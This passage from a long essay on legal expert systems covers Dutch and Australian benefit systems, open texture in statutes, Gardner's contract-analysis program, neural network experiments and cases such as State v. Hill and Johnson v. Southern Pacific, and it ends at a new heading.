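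A complete program needs more rules. Claimants who were under a legal disability when they acquired the knowledge may get extra time. If the defendant deliberately concealed the facts, neither the three-year limit nor the fifteen-year cut-off applies. A buyer gets a fresh right to sue if nobody with an interest in the house knew about the damage before the purchase. None of these rules is hard to apply, but a busy solicitor could overlook one that a program would check every time.

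The weak point in this calculation is the date of knowledge. Under the Act, this is when the claimant knew, or might reasonably have been expected to know, facts that would lead "a reasonable person" to think the damage serious enough to sue over. Suppose the owner had noticed a hairline crack in a wall on 1 September 1993. If that was enough, the deadline was 1 September 1996, four years earlier than in the first calculation. The program cannot determine which date is right, but the lawyer can run it with both and learn, before collecting evidence, that the whole claim may depend on the crack.

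### Dutch decisions checked against their files

The best measurements come from the Netherlands, where government agencies introduced legal expert systems in the 1990s. In *Applying ICTs in Juridical Decision-making bij Government Agencies in The Netherlands*, Groothuis (2006) reports two studies from her doctoral research. For each study, she drew up a checklist from the relevant statute and the general rules of administrative law, took a random sample of decisions and compared each decision with its file.

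One study concerned IHS, a system the Dutch Ministry of Planning developed in the late 1980s to decide claims for help with housing costs. It processed 75 percent of applications without human involvement, and an official supplied some of the data for the rest. The program wrote every decision letter, and nobody read them before they went out. Between July 1997 and July 1998 the ministry made 1,031,000 decisions on first applications, and Groothuis checked 200 of them.

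The other study looked at MR-ABW, a commercial system for general assistance, the Dutch benefit of last resort. About a fifth of Dutch municipalities used it. An official answered a series of questions, and the system showed an interim conclusion after each answer, then drafted a report and a decision that the official could edit. One municipality made 1,145 decisions on first applications in 1999, and the study covered 30 of them. Groothuis and Svensson first published the results in *Expert system support and juridical quality* (2000).

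| | Housing (IHS) | General assistance (MR-ABW) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions checked | 200 | 30 |
| Errors in content | 0 | 8 |
| Errors in wording | 16 | 12 |
| Errors in procedure | 5 | 5 |
| All errors | 21 | 25 |

None of the 200 housing decisions contained an error in content. Groothuis attributes this to the law, which was complicated but left no room for judgement at any step. However, a sample of 200 cannot rule out an error rate as high as about 1.5 percent, which would mean some 15,000 wrong decisions in that year.

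The program was worse at giving reasons. Dutch law requires an agency to state the grounds for a decision, and 16 of the letters failed to do so properly because some of the standard paragraphs left out steps in the reasoning. Any tenant whose case called for one of those paragraphs would have received an incomprehensible explanation. This is surprising because showing reasons was one of the main attractions of expert systems. But people had to write the standard paragraphs, so an explanation could be unclear even if the engine applied every rule correctly.

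The general assistance results are worse, and they vary with how much of the task the program covered. Of the 25 errors, only one arose in a task that the system fully supported, 16 arose where support was incomplete, and eight where there was none. In the fully supported task, a parent of a child under five missed an allowance that would have raised the benefit, probably because an official answered a question wrongly. In five of the 16 errors, officials sanctioned a claimant without first considering the required circumstances of the case. MR-ABW drafted the sanction but did not help officials weigh those circumstances.

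Groothuis concludes that errors arise especially where a system gives limited support, and that officials may rely on the program too much. The sanction cases fit this conclusion well. But the study does not report how many tasks fell into each category, so nobody can calculate error rates for supported and unsupported work. It also did not include decisions made without a program. The housing study complicates the conclusion further, because 19 of its 21 errors occurred in tasks that IHS fully supported. Full support seems to have prevented errors in the benefit amount much better than errors in the explanation.

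In the 1980s, Dutch researchers developed Tessec, a system for general assistance. Several studies found that it could improve decisions, but municipalities did not adopt it and its development stopped. Svensson (2002) points out that the MR systems, which municipalities later adopted widely, did the same job in much the same way. He attributes the difference in adoption to a change in attitudes towards the role of legislation during the 1990s. If he is right, Tessec's failure is weak evidence of a fault in its rules.

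### Australia and the commercial rule engine

Australian agencies took up the method at about the same time. In 1992 the Department of Veterans' Affairs hired SoftLaw to build CCPS, a system for processing compensation claims that included an expert system. *CCPS* (Burgess, Cremen and colleagues, 1994), a paper by SoftLaw staff, describes the system as the cornerstone of a project to improve the department's performance and reduce its costs. In IDM's *Highway to Government Pay*, SoftLaw reports that processing a claim took 150 days before the system and 60 days after it, with a 90 percent rise in productivity and savings of $2 million a year.

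These figures come from the supplier and measure speed and cost, whereas Groothuis measured whether decisions were lawful. The department was also reorganizing its work at the time, so some of the improvement may not have come from the rules. The system lasted, however, and in 2000–01 the national auditor, ANAO, examined its effect on the cost of decisions.

By 2003, rule-based systems were routine in Australian government. AUSPUBLAW's *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State* (2021) reports that an official review that year listed many major federal agencies using automated systems in their decisions, including the tax office and the Department of Defence. According to CIO Australia's *Government review finds humans better experts than software*, the review found such software useful but recommended that people keep control of the decisions and responsibility for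 them.

SoftLaw's product is also the clearest link between the early research and present-day software. According to Wyner, the company adopted key ideas from the British work on statutes as logic programs and added a controlled form of English for writing rules. The British work cannot have been the only source, since CIO Australia's *Business Rules Boost to Centrelink* traces the technology to research at the Australian National University in 1985, before the papers on nationality and supplementary benefit came out. The company changed its name more than once and eventually became part of Oracle, which sold the product to governments around the world. The Department of Veterans' Affairs later used Oracle's version for a public website, described in CIO Australia's *Veterans Affairs enlists Oracle for benefits self-assessment portal*. The site asks veterans about their service and medical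 conditions, then lists the benefits available to them and the forms they need.

### What the successful fields have in common

The law in these examples mostly uses terms that it defines itself, such as pensionable age. A claimant or an official can usually supply the facts, or the agency already holds them. Timmer and Rietveld (2019) say in *Rule-Based Systems for Decision Support and Decision-Making in Dutch Legal Practice* that a rule-based system can decide a case alone only where the data are objective and available and each choice is binary, such as whether somebody is over a certain age or was driving above a certain speed.

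Rule-based systems are also easier to justify when there are many similar cases. A ministry that makes a million housing decisions a year can afford to spend a great deal on one set of rules, but a barrister with an unusual case cannot. Timmer and Rietveld found the same pattern in private organizations when they interviewed 15 people with experience of rule-based systems. One reported that automating routine confidentiality agreements had saved a legal department about five percent of its budget. Lawyers tended to work around such software unless it saved them time.

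Government agencies also benefit from having the authority to apply the rules. If a provision can be read in two ways, the agency can choose one reading, put it in the program and use it for everybody until a court or the legislature corrects it. Two companies suing each other have no reason to accept the same program's reading. According to McCarty's summary in the history of the field, Bench-Capon argued in 1989 that government departments are full of "low-level adjudicators" who apply settled rules to routine claims, and that a program for them doesn't need the elaborate model of legal concepts that a higher court's work would require.

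Even in these fields, a program can apply every rule correctly and still reach wrong decisions if the facts it receives are wrong. Dutch agencies often base their decisions on one another's data. Timmer and Rietveld describe how an error in one agency's records can spread through several automated decisions and be hard for the citizen to correct, and they mention living people whom the records list as dead.

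### Present-day systems and the checklist objection

Dutch municipalities still use rule-based systems to decide benefit claims. The *Social Domain* entry of August 2025 in the government's Algorithm Register describes a question-and-answer "knowledge system" for social assistance that about 80 municipalities use. Another municipality's entry, updated in May 2026, also lists it as in use. An official works through set questions based on national and local policy. The program reuses information the municipality already holds and produces the decision and a report.

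Commercial rule engines have spread to other kinds of legal work. In 2016 the consultancy Prism Legal reported that the US tax authority's online assistant ran on Oracle's engine, and that several large law firms were building advice systems with a product called Neota Logic. One firm's system for complying with anti-bribery law had six clients then. Courts and legal aid groups offer people without a lawyer guided interviews that use their answers to fill in a court form. Some governments also publish tax and benefit rules as code that anybody can run. The best-known platform for this is OpenFisca, which began in France.

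Leith compares these programs to checklists and claims that nobody used them and that their promoters exaggerated their abilities. The claim about use is wrong for the Australian systems and for IHS, which had produced millions of decisions before he wrote. The charge of exaggeration is better supported. Butterworths promised expert judgement on two floppy disks, and most of the evidence for CCPS comes from the company that sold it.

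The comparison with a checklist is partly fair, since the Dutch register describes the current system's technical design as "decision trees". But a checklist does not calculate a housing allowance, choose between three limitation periods or draft a decision. The comparison is also not much of a criticism if the system's job is to make sure that an official asks every relevant question. A lot can depend on one answer, as the missing allowance for the parent of a young child shows.

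Too much trust in the checklist seems a more serious problem. The register describes the risks of the current system as very small because officials can always overrule it. The officials in Groothuis's study could also change MR-ABW's drafts. In 11 of the 30 decisions the draft gave inadequate reasons, and the officials corrected none of them.

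## What happened when the law used a vague word?

MR-ABW left officials to weigh a claimant's circumstances themselves. A rule base can include an instruction to weigh something, but a person still has to do it. The same problem arises wherever a statute uses a word such as "reasonable" or "suitable" without defining it. Builders of legal expert systems knew this from the start and tried several ways of coping. One researcher, Anne Gardner, wrote a program mainly to find where the problem arose.

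### No vehicles in the park

The usual example comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who asked in 1961 what a rule against vehicles in a park covers. It plainly covers a car, but it is less obvious whether it covers a bicycle, a toy car or a tank that serves as a war memorial. Hart thought every legal rule has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases in which a judge has to use discretion. He called this open texture, a phrase he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who had argued that no definition can provide for every future discovery.

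A longer rule helps only up to a point. The council could add that bicycles count and toy cars don't, but it would still be unclear whether electric scooters do. Hart thought lawmakers should not even aim for a rule detailed enough to settle every case in advance.

For people writing programs, the worrying part was his conclusion that applying a rule in the penumbra "cannot be a matter of deduction". Deduction is what an inference engine does. Bench-Capon and Visser, in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*, report the argument that this rules out expert systems in law altogether. The usual reply was that the core still leaves plenty of work. Gordon (1990), in *An Abductive Theory of Legal Issues*, spells out what the reply assumes. For each vague term, the rule base contains rules for the things that certainly fall under it:

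```
X is banned from the park if X is a vehicle
X is a vehicle if X is a car
X is a vehicle if X is a motorcycle
```

A case is clear if the rules and facts together prove the result or its opposite. Otherwise it is hard, and the rules cannot decide it.

The program can prove that a car is banned. Neither rule about vehicles covers a skateboard, so the outcome depends on how the programmer meant the list. If the list is a complete definition, a skateboard is not a vehicle and may enter. If it contains only the certain cases, the program should report that the rules don't settle the matter. Bench-Capon and Visser point out that the two programs could contain exactly the same rules. They credit the second reading to the researcher Schild, who later added rules for things that certainly fall outside a term, such as a pram in this example. His program could then answer yes, answer no, or give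 no answer. This is a fair model of Hart's picture, but it doesn't decide whether the skateboard may enter.

### Where the chain of rules ends

The Imperial College team treated every definition in their nationality program as complete, which left all the vagueness in the terms that no rule defined. For instance, a rule about naturalization leads to a list of requirements that includes good character, but no further rule defines good character. Sergot and colleagues mention two more such phrases, "having reasonable excuse" and "having sufficient knowledge of English".

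These phrases caused little trouble in the nationality program because they occur only at the lowest level of detail. But as Bench-Capon and Visser observe, a logic program of this type does not distinguish a vague condition, such as showing good cause for a late claim, from a precise one, such as being over 65. It treats each condition as either true or false, and somebody has to enter which.

### Asking the person who came for the answer

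The simplest approach was to ask the user whether the vague word applied. Bench-Capon's *Open Texture and Argumentation* illustrates the result with an invented benefit for pensioners whose normal residence is "hard to heat". The program asks whether Peter is a pensioner, where he normally lives, and whether 23 Acacia Avenue is hard to heat. The user answers yes to the last question, and the program outputs that Peter is entitled to the money.

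The questions look alike, but they require different kinds of knowledge. Peter knows his own age, and he may know that wind comes in round the window frames. But he doesn't know whether that makes the house hard to heat in law, which depends on what courts and adjudicators have accepted in earlier cases. Bench-Capon imagines that the courts might treat any house with an occupant over eighty as hard to heat. A woman of 82 in a snug flat would then type "no" and lose a benefit she was entitled to. If she asked the program to explain, its only explanation would be that she had said the flat was not hard to heat.

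As with the serious breach of contract, the program leaves the legal question to the user and does only the easy part, which is combining "pensioner" with "hard to heat". Its results can also be inconsistent, because neighbours in identical houses may give different answers and each will get a definite result. The method is more defensible when the user is an official with authority to decide the point, but the program still doesn't help the official decide it.

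### Answers with a condition attached

The nationality program gives more honest answers by making them conditional, for example that Peter is a citizen "if he is of good character". The user can see which part of the answer rests on the rules and which remains open, and can ask somebody who knows the law about the open part.

Such an answer is not much use to a person with an old theft conviction, who probably wanted to know whether the conviction matters. The answer also gets longer with every vague term the engine meets, and it doesn't show whether a requirement such as good character is a formality for a particular applicant or a serious obstacle, perhaps the only point in dispute.

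Assuming that a vague term applies keeps a claim open only if the claimant has to show that the term applies. Suppose a benefit is payable unless the claimant behaved unreasonably in leaving a job. If the program assumes that "unreasonably" applies, the claim fails and the program gives no conditional answer. The programmer therefore has to work out, for each term, which assumption keeps the claim open.

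### Rules of thumb

A more ambitious method was to write further rules that reduce the vague term to concrete facts. Sergot and colleagues describe these as rules of thumb that come from analysing earlier cases and may not cover every new one, and they deliberately kept such rules out of the nationality program. Capper and Susskind used this method in the Latent Damage System. *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (Bench-Capon, 1993) lists that system as the example of encoding an expert's judgement.

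For the heating benefit, an expert might say that a house is hard to heat if its winter fuel bill exceeds some figure. The program can then ask the user for the bill. But a pensioner who cannot afford to heat a draughty house will have a small bill, so she will not qualify under this rule. Bench-Capon and Marek Sergot rejected such substitutes in a 1988 paper because they impose an interpretation without justification and may not match what a court decides. They also rejected using numbers to express how far a vague term applied, writing that "the appearance of precision and the appearance of generality are spurious".

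The harm a rule of thumb does depends largely on what the program concludes when the rule's condition isn't met. If a high heating bill is enough to qualify but a low one leaves the question open, the rule saves work in obvious cases and does no harm in the others. If the program treats a low bill as proof that the house is easy to heat, the expert's shortcut has replaced the statute. A user who sees only the final answer cannot tell which way the program used the rule.

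### Rules for both sides

Bench-Capon and Sergot proposed that the program should contain reasons for applying the term and reasons against, even though they would sometimes contradict each other. With some invented reasons, the rules for the heating benefit might look like this:

```
H is hard to heat      if H has solid walls and no insulation
H is hard to heat      if a person over 80 lives in H
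H is not hard to heat  if H has modern central heating
```

For an uninsulated house with a new boiler, the engine can prove both that the house is hard to heat and that it is not. This contradiction would have been a fault in the nationality program, but here each proof is an argument for one side. Bench-Capon and Sergot thought this was closer to how adjudicators settle vague terms in practice, since they hear both arguments, accept one, and so influence how people use the term afterwards.

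This is better than asking a bare question, because the user learns which facts matter and why. But somebody still has to choose between the arguments, and Bench-Capon says that they left this to the user because they had nothing better. Automating the choice would have required a way to represent "what it is that makes an argument persuasive", and he traces much of the later research in the field to that problem.

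Even if a program could choose, it could still produce only the arguments that somebody had written into it. *Formalizing multiple interpretation of legal knowledge* objects to full automation because it would confine the reasoning to interpretations that the programmer anticipated, and concludes that users must be able to add their own knowledge. A lawyer might argue that a house is hard to heat because the tenant's illness requires an unusually warm bedroom, but the rules above have no place for that argument unless somebody thought of it in advance. This is a serious limit because open texture concerns the cases that nobody foresaw.

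Bench-Capon concluded in 1993 that neither these methods nor comparison with precedents had fully succeeded. All of them needed a great deal of skilled work and an expert to analyse the concept.

### A program that looked for hard questions

Gardner had a law degree and a doctorate in computer science, both from Stanford. In her 1984 thesis, *Artificial intelligence approach to legal reasoning*, she argued that a legal program must be able to distinguish the questions it can competently answer from those that lawyers could seriously argue either way. This distinction matters because an adviser who gives a firm answer to a doubtful question does more harm than one who admits the doubt.

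Gardner chose the part of contract law that decides whether an offer and an acceptance have produced a contract. It needs little legal background, and American law schools set examination questions on it. It also comes mostly from court decisions, so its problems are "rule-guided but not rule-governed", as Evens (1989) puts it in *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to Legal Reasoning*, a review of the book Gardner based on her thesis.

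The program went through the events in order and tracked the legal position after each one. The parties start with no legal relations, have a pending offer once one is made, and have a contract once it is accepted. To decide whether an event counted as an offer, the program applied an if-then rule with nine conditions. Some conditions used terms that no further rule defined. For these terms, the program used common-sense rules about the ordinary meaning of words, along with stored examples of what a term does and does not cover. The examples were typical situations, not actual precedents.

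If the rules and examples settled a question, the program treated it as easy and answered it. It classed a question as hard if competing rules led to opposite conclusions, or if the rules gave no answer and the examples did not resolve the doubt. For a hard question, it followed each possible answer separately instead of choosing one, and its final output was a tree whose branches showed the consequences of each.

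Her main test problem was an exam-style question about whether a buyer and a seller of salt had made a contract. On 1 July the buyer sent a telegram saying that it had customers for salt and asking "Will you supply carload at $2.40 per cwt?" On 12 July the seller wired back, accepting "your offer" and asking for cash on delivery. The next day the buyer posted a purchase order worded as an acceptance of the seller's offer, with a printed term on the back allowing thirty days to pay. Later that day somebody else offered the buyer salt at $2.30, and the buyer wired the seller to ignore the order. That telegram arrived the same day, and the purchase order arrived the day after.

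*Computer-Aided Law?*, a student paper by Greenspun, follows the program through this problem. The program found eight ways to analyse the first telegram. One made it an offer, and the other seven left the parties' legal position unchanged. Some of the seven were absurd, such as treating the remark about having customers as the supposed offer, but two deserved attention. The terms may not have been certain enough, since the buyer never said when it would pay, or the buyer may not have appeared ready to commit itself. Because all seven led to the same legal position, the program merged them and continued with two possibilities, an offer or no offer. By the end of the problem, the number of possibilities had grown to nine.

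Greenspun stresses that this pruning is important. A computer could easily have searched thousands of branches, but a person has to read the result. Nine possibilities with the doubtful points marked are fairly close to what an examiner wants from a student, who gets credit for spotting the issues even without resolving them.

When neither the rules nor the examples settled a question, the program could only report it. Gardner had planned a further level of knowledge for resolving points on which lawyers could reasonably disagree. She had not built it when her book came out in 1987, and wrote that it would need much more research.

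The program also could not read the telegrams, so Gardner translated each one by hand into logical formulas. The seller's brief acceptance took at least nine. One formula recorded that the message presupposed an earlier offer, and another that its literal force was that of a declaration. These readings are sensible, but a person made them, and they are part of the analysis a law student would have to do. In *Critical note*, his review of the book, Susskind objects that few lawyers would learn such a language. He also doubts that her way of sorting easy questions from hard ones would work in larger areas of law, and remarks that "it would be nice to see a working system".

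Gordon describes a dispute over whether clear cases exist for a program to find. Leith denied that they do, citing apparently clear cases that courts had decided unexpectedly, and Susskind replied that Leith was talking about clear rules and had missed the point about clear cases. Gordon thinks Leith has found a real weakness, because courts sometimes change a rule while applying it rather than merely filling its gaps. He suggests calling a case clear if every known interpretation of the law leads to the same result, which a program could check. The label would be provisional, since a later decision might add an interpretation that makes the case hard, but lawyers' confidence about clear cases is provisional in the same way.

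Gardner did not think the problem was close to a solution. In *Rules and Cases for Legal Reasoning*, a later paper based on a real case, she wrote that computational models had "barely begun to reflect" the complicated roles of rules and cases. She listed argument over the logical structure of a rule among the neglected matters.

### Is it enough to isolate the question?

Susskind defended simpler programs than Gardner's, which would ask the user plain questions and leave the vague ones for the user to decide. He thought such programs only needed more knowledgeable users, by which he meant lawyers who know a field broadly but lack detailed knowledge of one part of it. In his view, a program could help these lawyers by solving "clear cases of the expert domain", which are easy for a specialist and very difficult for everybody else. In Gordon's summary of the same defence from Susskind's 1987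 book, the core of certainty is large enough to make such programs useful, and lawyers can be trusted to recognize when they have left it.

Bench-Capon and Visser find this unsatisfying because someone has to separate the easy cases from the hard ones before the program can safely be used on the easy ones, and much of what is distinctive about legal reasoning seems to occur in the hard cases.

A claim for negligence is a severe test of the defence. Suppose that a customer slips on spilled milk in a supermarket and breaks a wrist. The staff had last checked the aisle forty minutes earlier. In outline, the rule might be:

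```
D is liable to C for negligence
   if D owed C a duty of care
   and D failed to take reasonable care
   and that failure caused C's injury
   and the injury was a foreseeable kind of harm
   and C sued in time
```

Most of this case is straightforward. A shop owes its customers a duty of care, people who slip on wet floors foreseeably break bones, and the customer went to a solicitor within a month. The parties will argue about whether forty minutes was too long. The answer decides whether the shop failed to take reasonable care, and probably also whether any failure caused the fall.

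A program that requires the solicitor to enter whether the shop took reasonable care leaves the solicitor to decide the case. One that outputs only that the shop is liable if it failed to take reasonable care repeats what any first-year law student knows. A rule of thumb that shops must check their floors every thirty minutes would give a definite result, but the right interval surely differs between a busy Saturday and a quiet Tuesday, and no court has to accept the figure. Competing rules work best here because they could prompt the solicitor to find out how long the milk had been there, whether the shop had a regular system of inspection, and whether anybody had reported the spill, although a printed checklist would do this almost as well.

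By contrast, the Latent Damage System tells the solicitor something new about the cracked foundations. The vague phrase is part of a calculation that a solicitor could easily get wrong, and running the program with both dates of knowledge shows whether anybody needs to argue about the phrase.

The defence that a program could leave vague words to its user seems right where the surrounding rules are difficult, and weak where they are trivial. Its strength also depends on the user. A lawyer asked about "reasonable care" will recognize a question that needs research, while a pensioner asked about "hard to heat" will probably think of draughts rather than the legal meaning. Accepting this defence also means accepting that the programs could not adjudicate, since a judge who sent every question of reasonableness back to the parties would decide very few negligence cases.

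### Could a program learn what the word means?

Perhaps a program could infer the conditions for a vague term from decided cases, even if nobody can write them down. Bench-Capon tested this in 1993 with neural networks, programs that adjust numerical weights until their outputs match a set of examples. He invented a benefit for pensioners visiting a spouse in hospital. It had six precise conditions, on matters such as age, savings and distance, which the networks had to discover. He trained three networks on 2,400 cases, each described by 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones.

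On 2,000 new cases, the networks were right between 98.75 and 99.25 percent of the time. When he examined how they reached their answers, he found that all three ignored the distance condition and two ignored the age condition. They scored well because most claimants who failed one condition also failed another. By his calculation, a program that applied only four of the six conditions could get almost 99 percent right. On test cases in which unsuccessful claimants failed just one condition, accuracy fell to between 72 and 77 percent.

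Training on cases that failed only one condition improved the results considerably, and two of the networks then scored about 98 percent on the harder test. But Bench-Capon could construct those training cases only because he already knew the rules. Nobody has such rules for a real vague term, so nobody could tell from the score alone whether the program had learned the right reasons. This matters more in law than in handwriting recognition because the losing party is entitled to know why it lost.

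Large language models can at least discuss whether forty minutes was too long, but Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose limiting what people rely on them for. A language model translates the law into formal code, and a separate program checks the code and the steps of the argument. For a deadline or a tax calculation, the checker can guarantee that the result follows from the coded rules. For a standard such as reasonableness, it can guarantee only that the argument covers each required point and that each step follows from the one before. The system marks where it has used judgement so that a human reviewer can disagree. Gardner wanted something similar in 1984, but she had to write the formulas herself.

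The article is a proposal with worked examples, and the experimental figures it relies on concern translation. Heydari and Leowald cite a 2025 experiment in which Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger gave the language model GPT-4.1 a few examples and had it translate French tax law into Catala, a programming language designed for statutes. Of the resulting code, 88.8 percent was syntactically valid, meaning that it followed Catala's grammar, but valid code can still misstate the law. Outside law, other researchers have reached 99 percent soundness by having models produce several translations and checking that they are logically equivalent. Neither figure measures how well a model applies a vague term, and better translation would not make such a term easier to apply. Several flawless translations of the negligence rule could be logically equivalent, and each would still contain the condition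 that the shop failed to take reasonable care, with no rule for deciding whether it had.

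## Whose reading of the law went into the program?

Encoding a provision requires deciding how its conditions fit together as well as what its words mean. The words "and", "or" and "unless" join the conditions, and a reader can often group them in more than one way. This syntactic ambiguity can go unnoticed in a statute for years, but a programmer has to resolve it, knowingly or not, before writing the rule.

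### When "and" meant "or"

Louisiana prosecuted John Lee Hill over an anonymous telephone call to a woman in October 1962. According to *State v. Hill* (1963), the opinion that Justice Hamiter wrote for the state's supreme court, the prosecution alleged that Hill had told the woman he wanted to have sex with her, and it relied on no other threat. The statute said that nobody may make an anonymous local call and use in it obscene or indecent language, obscene suggestions or proposals "and threats of any kind whatsoever". If "and" has its usual meaning, the crime needs both obscenity and a threat:

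```
X commits the offence
   if X makes an anonymous local call
   and X uses obscene language in the call
   and X makes a threat in the call
```

If "and" only adds another item to a list of forbidden things, either is enough, and a programmer needs two rules:

```
X commits the offence
   if X makes an anonymous local call
   and X uses obscene language in the call

X commits the offence
   if X makes an anonymous local call
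   and X makes a threat in the call
```

The trial judge took the strict reading and threw out the charge. On appeal, the prosecution did not dispute that reading and argued only that an anonymous proposal of sex amounts to a threat. Both sides and the judge thought an earlier case had made a threat essential. The supreme court said they had misread that case, in which it had only assumed the strict reading for the sake of argument. It then held that "and" meant "or" and sent Hill's case back to the lower court.

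The court relied mainly on the statute's history. The original 1954 version banned obscene calls and did not mention threats. The legislature added the words about threats in 1958, and the court thought it had obviously meant to widen the ban. On the strict reading, the amendment would have legalized every obscene call made without a threat. In 1963 the legislature replaced "and" with "or", which the court took as confirmation of that intent.

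A careful programmer working in 1962 would probably have chosen the wrong rule. Sergot and colleagues hoped that people would trust their nationality program because they could compare its rules with the text of the Act, but in this case the court rejected the rule closest to the text. Asking lawyers would not have helped, since the lawyers on both sides agreed on the strict reading. According to a legal encyclopedia that Hamiter quotes, courts "have power to change and will change 'and' to 'or'" when the context requires it. A programmer, who lacks that power, has to guess when a court will use it.

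Courts still encounter laws that can be read in more than one way. In 2024, according to the Daily Journal, the Supreme Court of California had to decide whether the crime of dissuading a witness requires only deterring the person from helping the prosecution, or also deterring them from filing a complaint. The court found the two readings "equally plausible".

### Forty-eight readings of two sentences

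Since 1957, Layman Allen had wanted drafters to remove this kind of doubt. He and his colleague Charles Saxon later found that a two-sentence provision had 48 possible readings.

The number is large because the possible answers to separate doubts multiply. The Louisiana statute has at least one more possible reading, in which obscene language is a crime on its own but an obscene suggestion or proposal is a crime only if a threat comes with it. A provision with five independent doubts, each with two possible answers, has 32 readings. If one doubt has three possible answers, there are 48. Many of these readings may be silly, and several may give the same result in most cases. But whoever encodes the provision in the ordinary way picks one of the 48, and the finished program does not record the others.

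In *More IA needed in AI*, Allen and Saxon (1991) raised this as a general complaint about the legal expert systems of the time. "IA" stands for interpretation assistance, software that helps people deal with the different possible structures of a rule. They built a prototype called MULTINT. *Legal interpretation in expert systems* traces the difficulty to the encoding, in which each symbol has only one meaning, and proposes linking one legal text to several encoded meanings. It also recommends practitioners' manuals on interpretation as a better guide for designers than most legal theory, which scholars wrote to justify judicial decisions or propose reforms.

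In his 2017 book *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Analytics*, Kevin Ashley asked who should choose which reading of the law goes into a program, and pointed out that legal experts might disagree (recounted in Morris, 2020, *Spreadsheets for Legal Reasoning*). A court can choose because its decision binds the parties, and a government agency can choose for its own claims until a court corrects it. The student who translated most of the British Nationality Act without expert legal help had neither kind of authority. That did little harm in an experiment, but if officials had used the program, her reading would in effect have been the law for every applicant who didn't appeal.

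### Agreed facts and opposite results

Drafting in numbered conditions, as Allen proposed, can remove doubts about structure, but reasonable arguments may still support opposite results even when everybody agrees on the facts and the rule. Donald Berman, a law professor, and Carole Hafner, a computer scientist, focused on this problem, called legal indeterminacy, in a 1987 article on logic-based models of law. Their example was a railway accident.

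In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Johnson v. Southern Pacific Company* (1904), Johnson was the head brakeman on a freight train between San Francisco and Ogden, Utah. In August 1900, at the town of Promontory, he was ordered to couple the engine to a dining car that was waiting on a side track for its next passenger train. Both vehicles had automatic couplers, but the couplers were of different makes and would not lock together. Johnson had to go between the vehicles to join them by hand. The bumpers crushed his hand, and he lost it.

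A federal statute of 1893 required automatic couplers, and an employee injured because a railroad had broken this requirement did not count as having accepted the risk. In outline, the rule was simple:

```
R breaks the Act
   if R uses vehicle V on its line
   and V is a car
   and V is used in moving interstate traffic
   and V is not equipped with the required couplers
```

The parties disagreed about whether a locomotive was a "car". Johnson's lawyers cited dictionaries and earlier cases that used the word for any railway vehicle, and pointed out that coupling an engine was as dangerous as coupling anything else. The railroad's lawyers argued that the word should be read in its popular sense and that a statute imposing penalties should be read narrowly. The parties also disagreed about whether the dining car was in interstate use while it stood on the side track. The railroad's lawyers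 argued that a car's status depended on its use at the time, and compared it to a chameleon changing colour. Johnson's lawyers replied that a car on a regular interstate run stays in interstate use until the railroad permanently withdraws it.

The last dispute was about the word "equipped". Each vehicle had a coupler that worked automatically with others of its own kind, so in one sense both were equipped. But Congress wanted to keep workers from having to go between the cars, and they still had to when the couplers didn't fit each other.

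The federal appeals court decided for the railroad. Quimbee's case summary, *Johnson v. Southern Pacific Co*, reports that the court concluded the locomotive was not a car and both vehicles were equipped as the Act required. Judge Thayer agreed with the result but disagreed with his colleagues about the meaning of "car" and about interstate use, according to the Supreme Court's opinion on FindLaw. The Supreme Court rejected the appeals court's view on every point and criticized its "inadmissible narrowness of construction".

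| | Is a locomotive a car? | Was the dining car in interstate use? | Were the vehicles properly equipped? | Who wins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals court majority | No | No | Yes | Railroad |
| Judge Thayer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Railroad |
| Supreme Court | Yes | Yes | No | Johnson |

A program with this rule could have usefully shown that the argument about whether a locomotive was a car might not matter. Johnson's lawyers argued that he should win even if it was not, because the dining car certainly was a car and could not couple automatically with the engine. Applying the rule to the dining car alone shows that this argument works. But the program would still have to ask its user whether the dining car was properly equipped. Johnson's lawyer would answer no, the railroad's lawyer would answer yes, and the program would give each a chain of reasons for ruling in their client's favor.

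Even a later statute did not make the Act's original meaning clear. In 1903 Congress amended the Act to mention locomotives expressly. The railroad's lawyers took this as proof that the original Act had left them out. Johnson's lawyers took it as a clarification of what the Act had always meant, and the Supreme Court agreed. The Louisiana court reasoned the same way about its own legislature's switch from "and" to "or". Both inferences are sensible, but the opposite ones are not absurd, and a court can't choose between them by logic alone.

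### Can logic argue both sides?

Berman and Hafner concluded from such cases that although nobody can validly prove both a conclusion and its opposite from the same premises, "in the law, such a 'logical impossibility' seems to be precisely what happens". Morris quotes the passage from Ashley's book.

The argument needs one qualification, which is that the premises must be consistent. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. If the same premises validly proved that the railroad broke the Act and that it didn't, they could not all be true together. Classical logic does allow proofs from inconsistent premises, but it allows far too many of them:

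```
1. The railroad broke the Act.
2. The railroad did not break the Act.
3. The railroad broke the Act, or Johnson owned it.   (from 1)
4. Johnson owned the railroad.                        (from 2 and 3)
```

Line 3 follows because an "or" statement is true if either part is. Line 2 rules out the part about breaking the Act, which leaves the part about ownership. The same steps would prove any other statement, so a classical rule base that contains a contradiction is useless. Researchers later developed logics that can hold opposing arguments without this result.

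However, it is doubtful that the two sides in Johnson's case reasoned from the same premises. They shared the facts and the wording of the statute, but these prove neither result. Johnson's side added the premise that a car is equipped only if its coupler works with the vehicle next to it, and the railroad's side added that any automatic coupler will do. Each argument is then valid. A program can represent both in classical logic if it keeps them apart, but it cannot combine them in one consistent rule base and present the result as the law. Anne Gardner's contract program kept competing answers apart by following each answer to a hard question on its own branch. Berman and Hafner's objection is therefore strong against programs that give a single answer to a contested question, but weaker against using logic at all.

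Two years later, Berman and Hafner (1989), in *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence to Help Solve the Crisis*, discussed an invented case in which lawyers could not agree on the rule itself. A home buyer asks a broker whether a house has water problems. The broker truthfully answers that he knows of none, and the basement soon floods. Fifty years earlier, they wrote, the broker would have been liable only if he had lied. By 1989 a court might also hold him liable for failing to inspect the house properly, since brokers can spot defects that buyers miss and can spread the cost over all their customers. Another court could just as reasonably keep the older rule.

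They thought programs made of abstract legal rules would do little to reduce such litigation, because lawyers base their decisions on how they expect judges and juries to apply the rules. But they accepted that such a program could help an administrator decide whether somebody had reached 65 and qualified for a retirement benefit.

### Leith's attack

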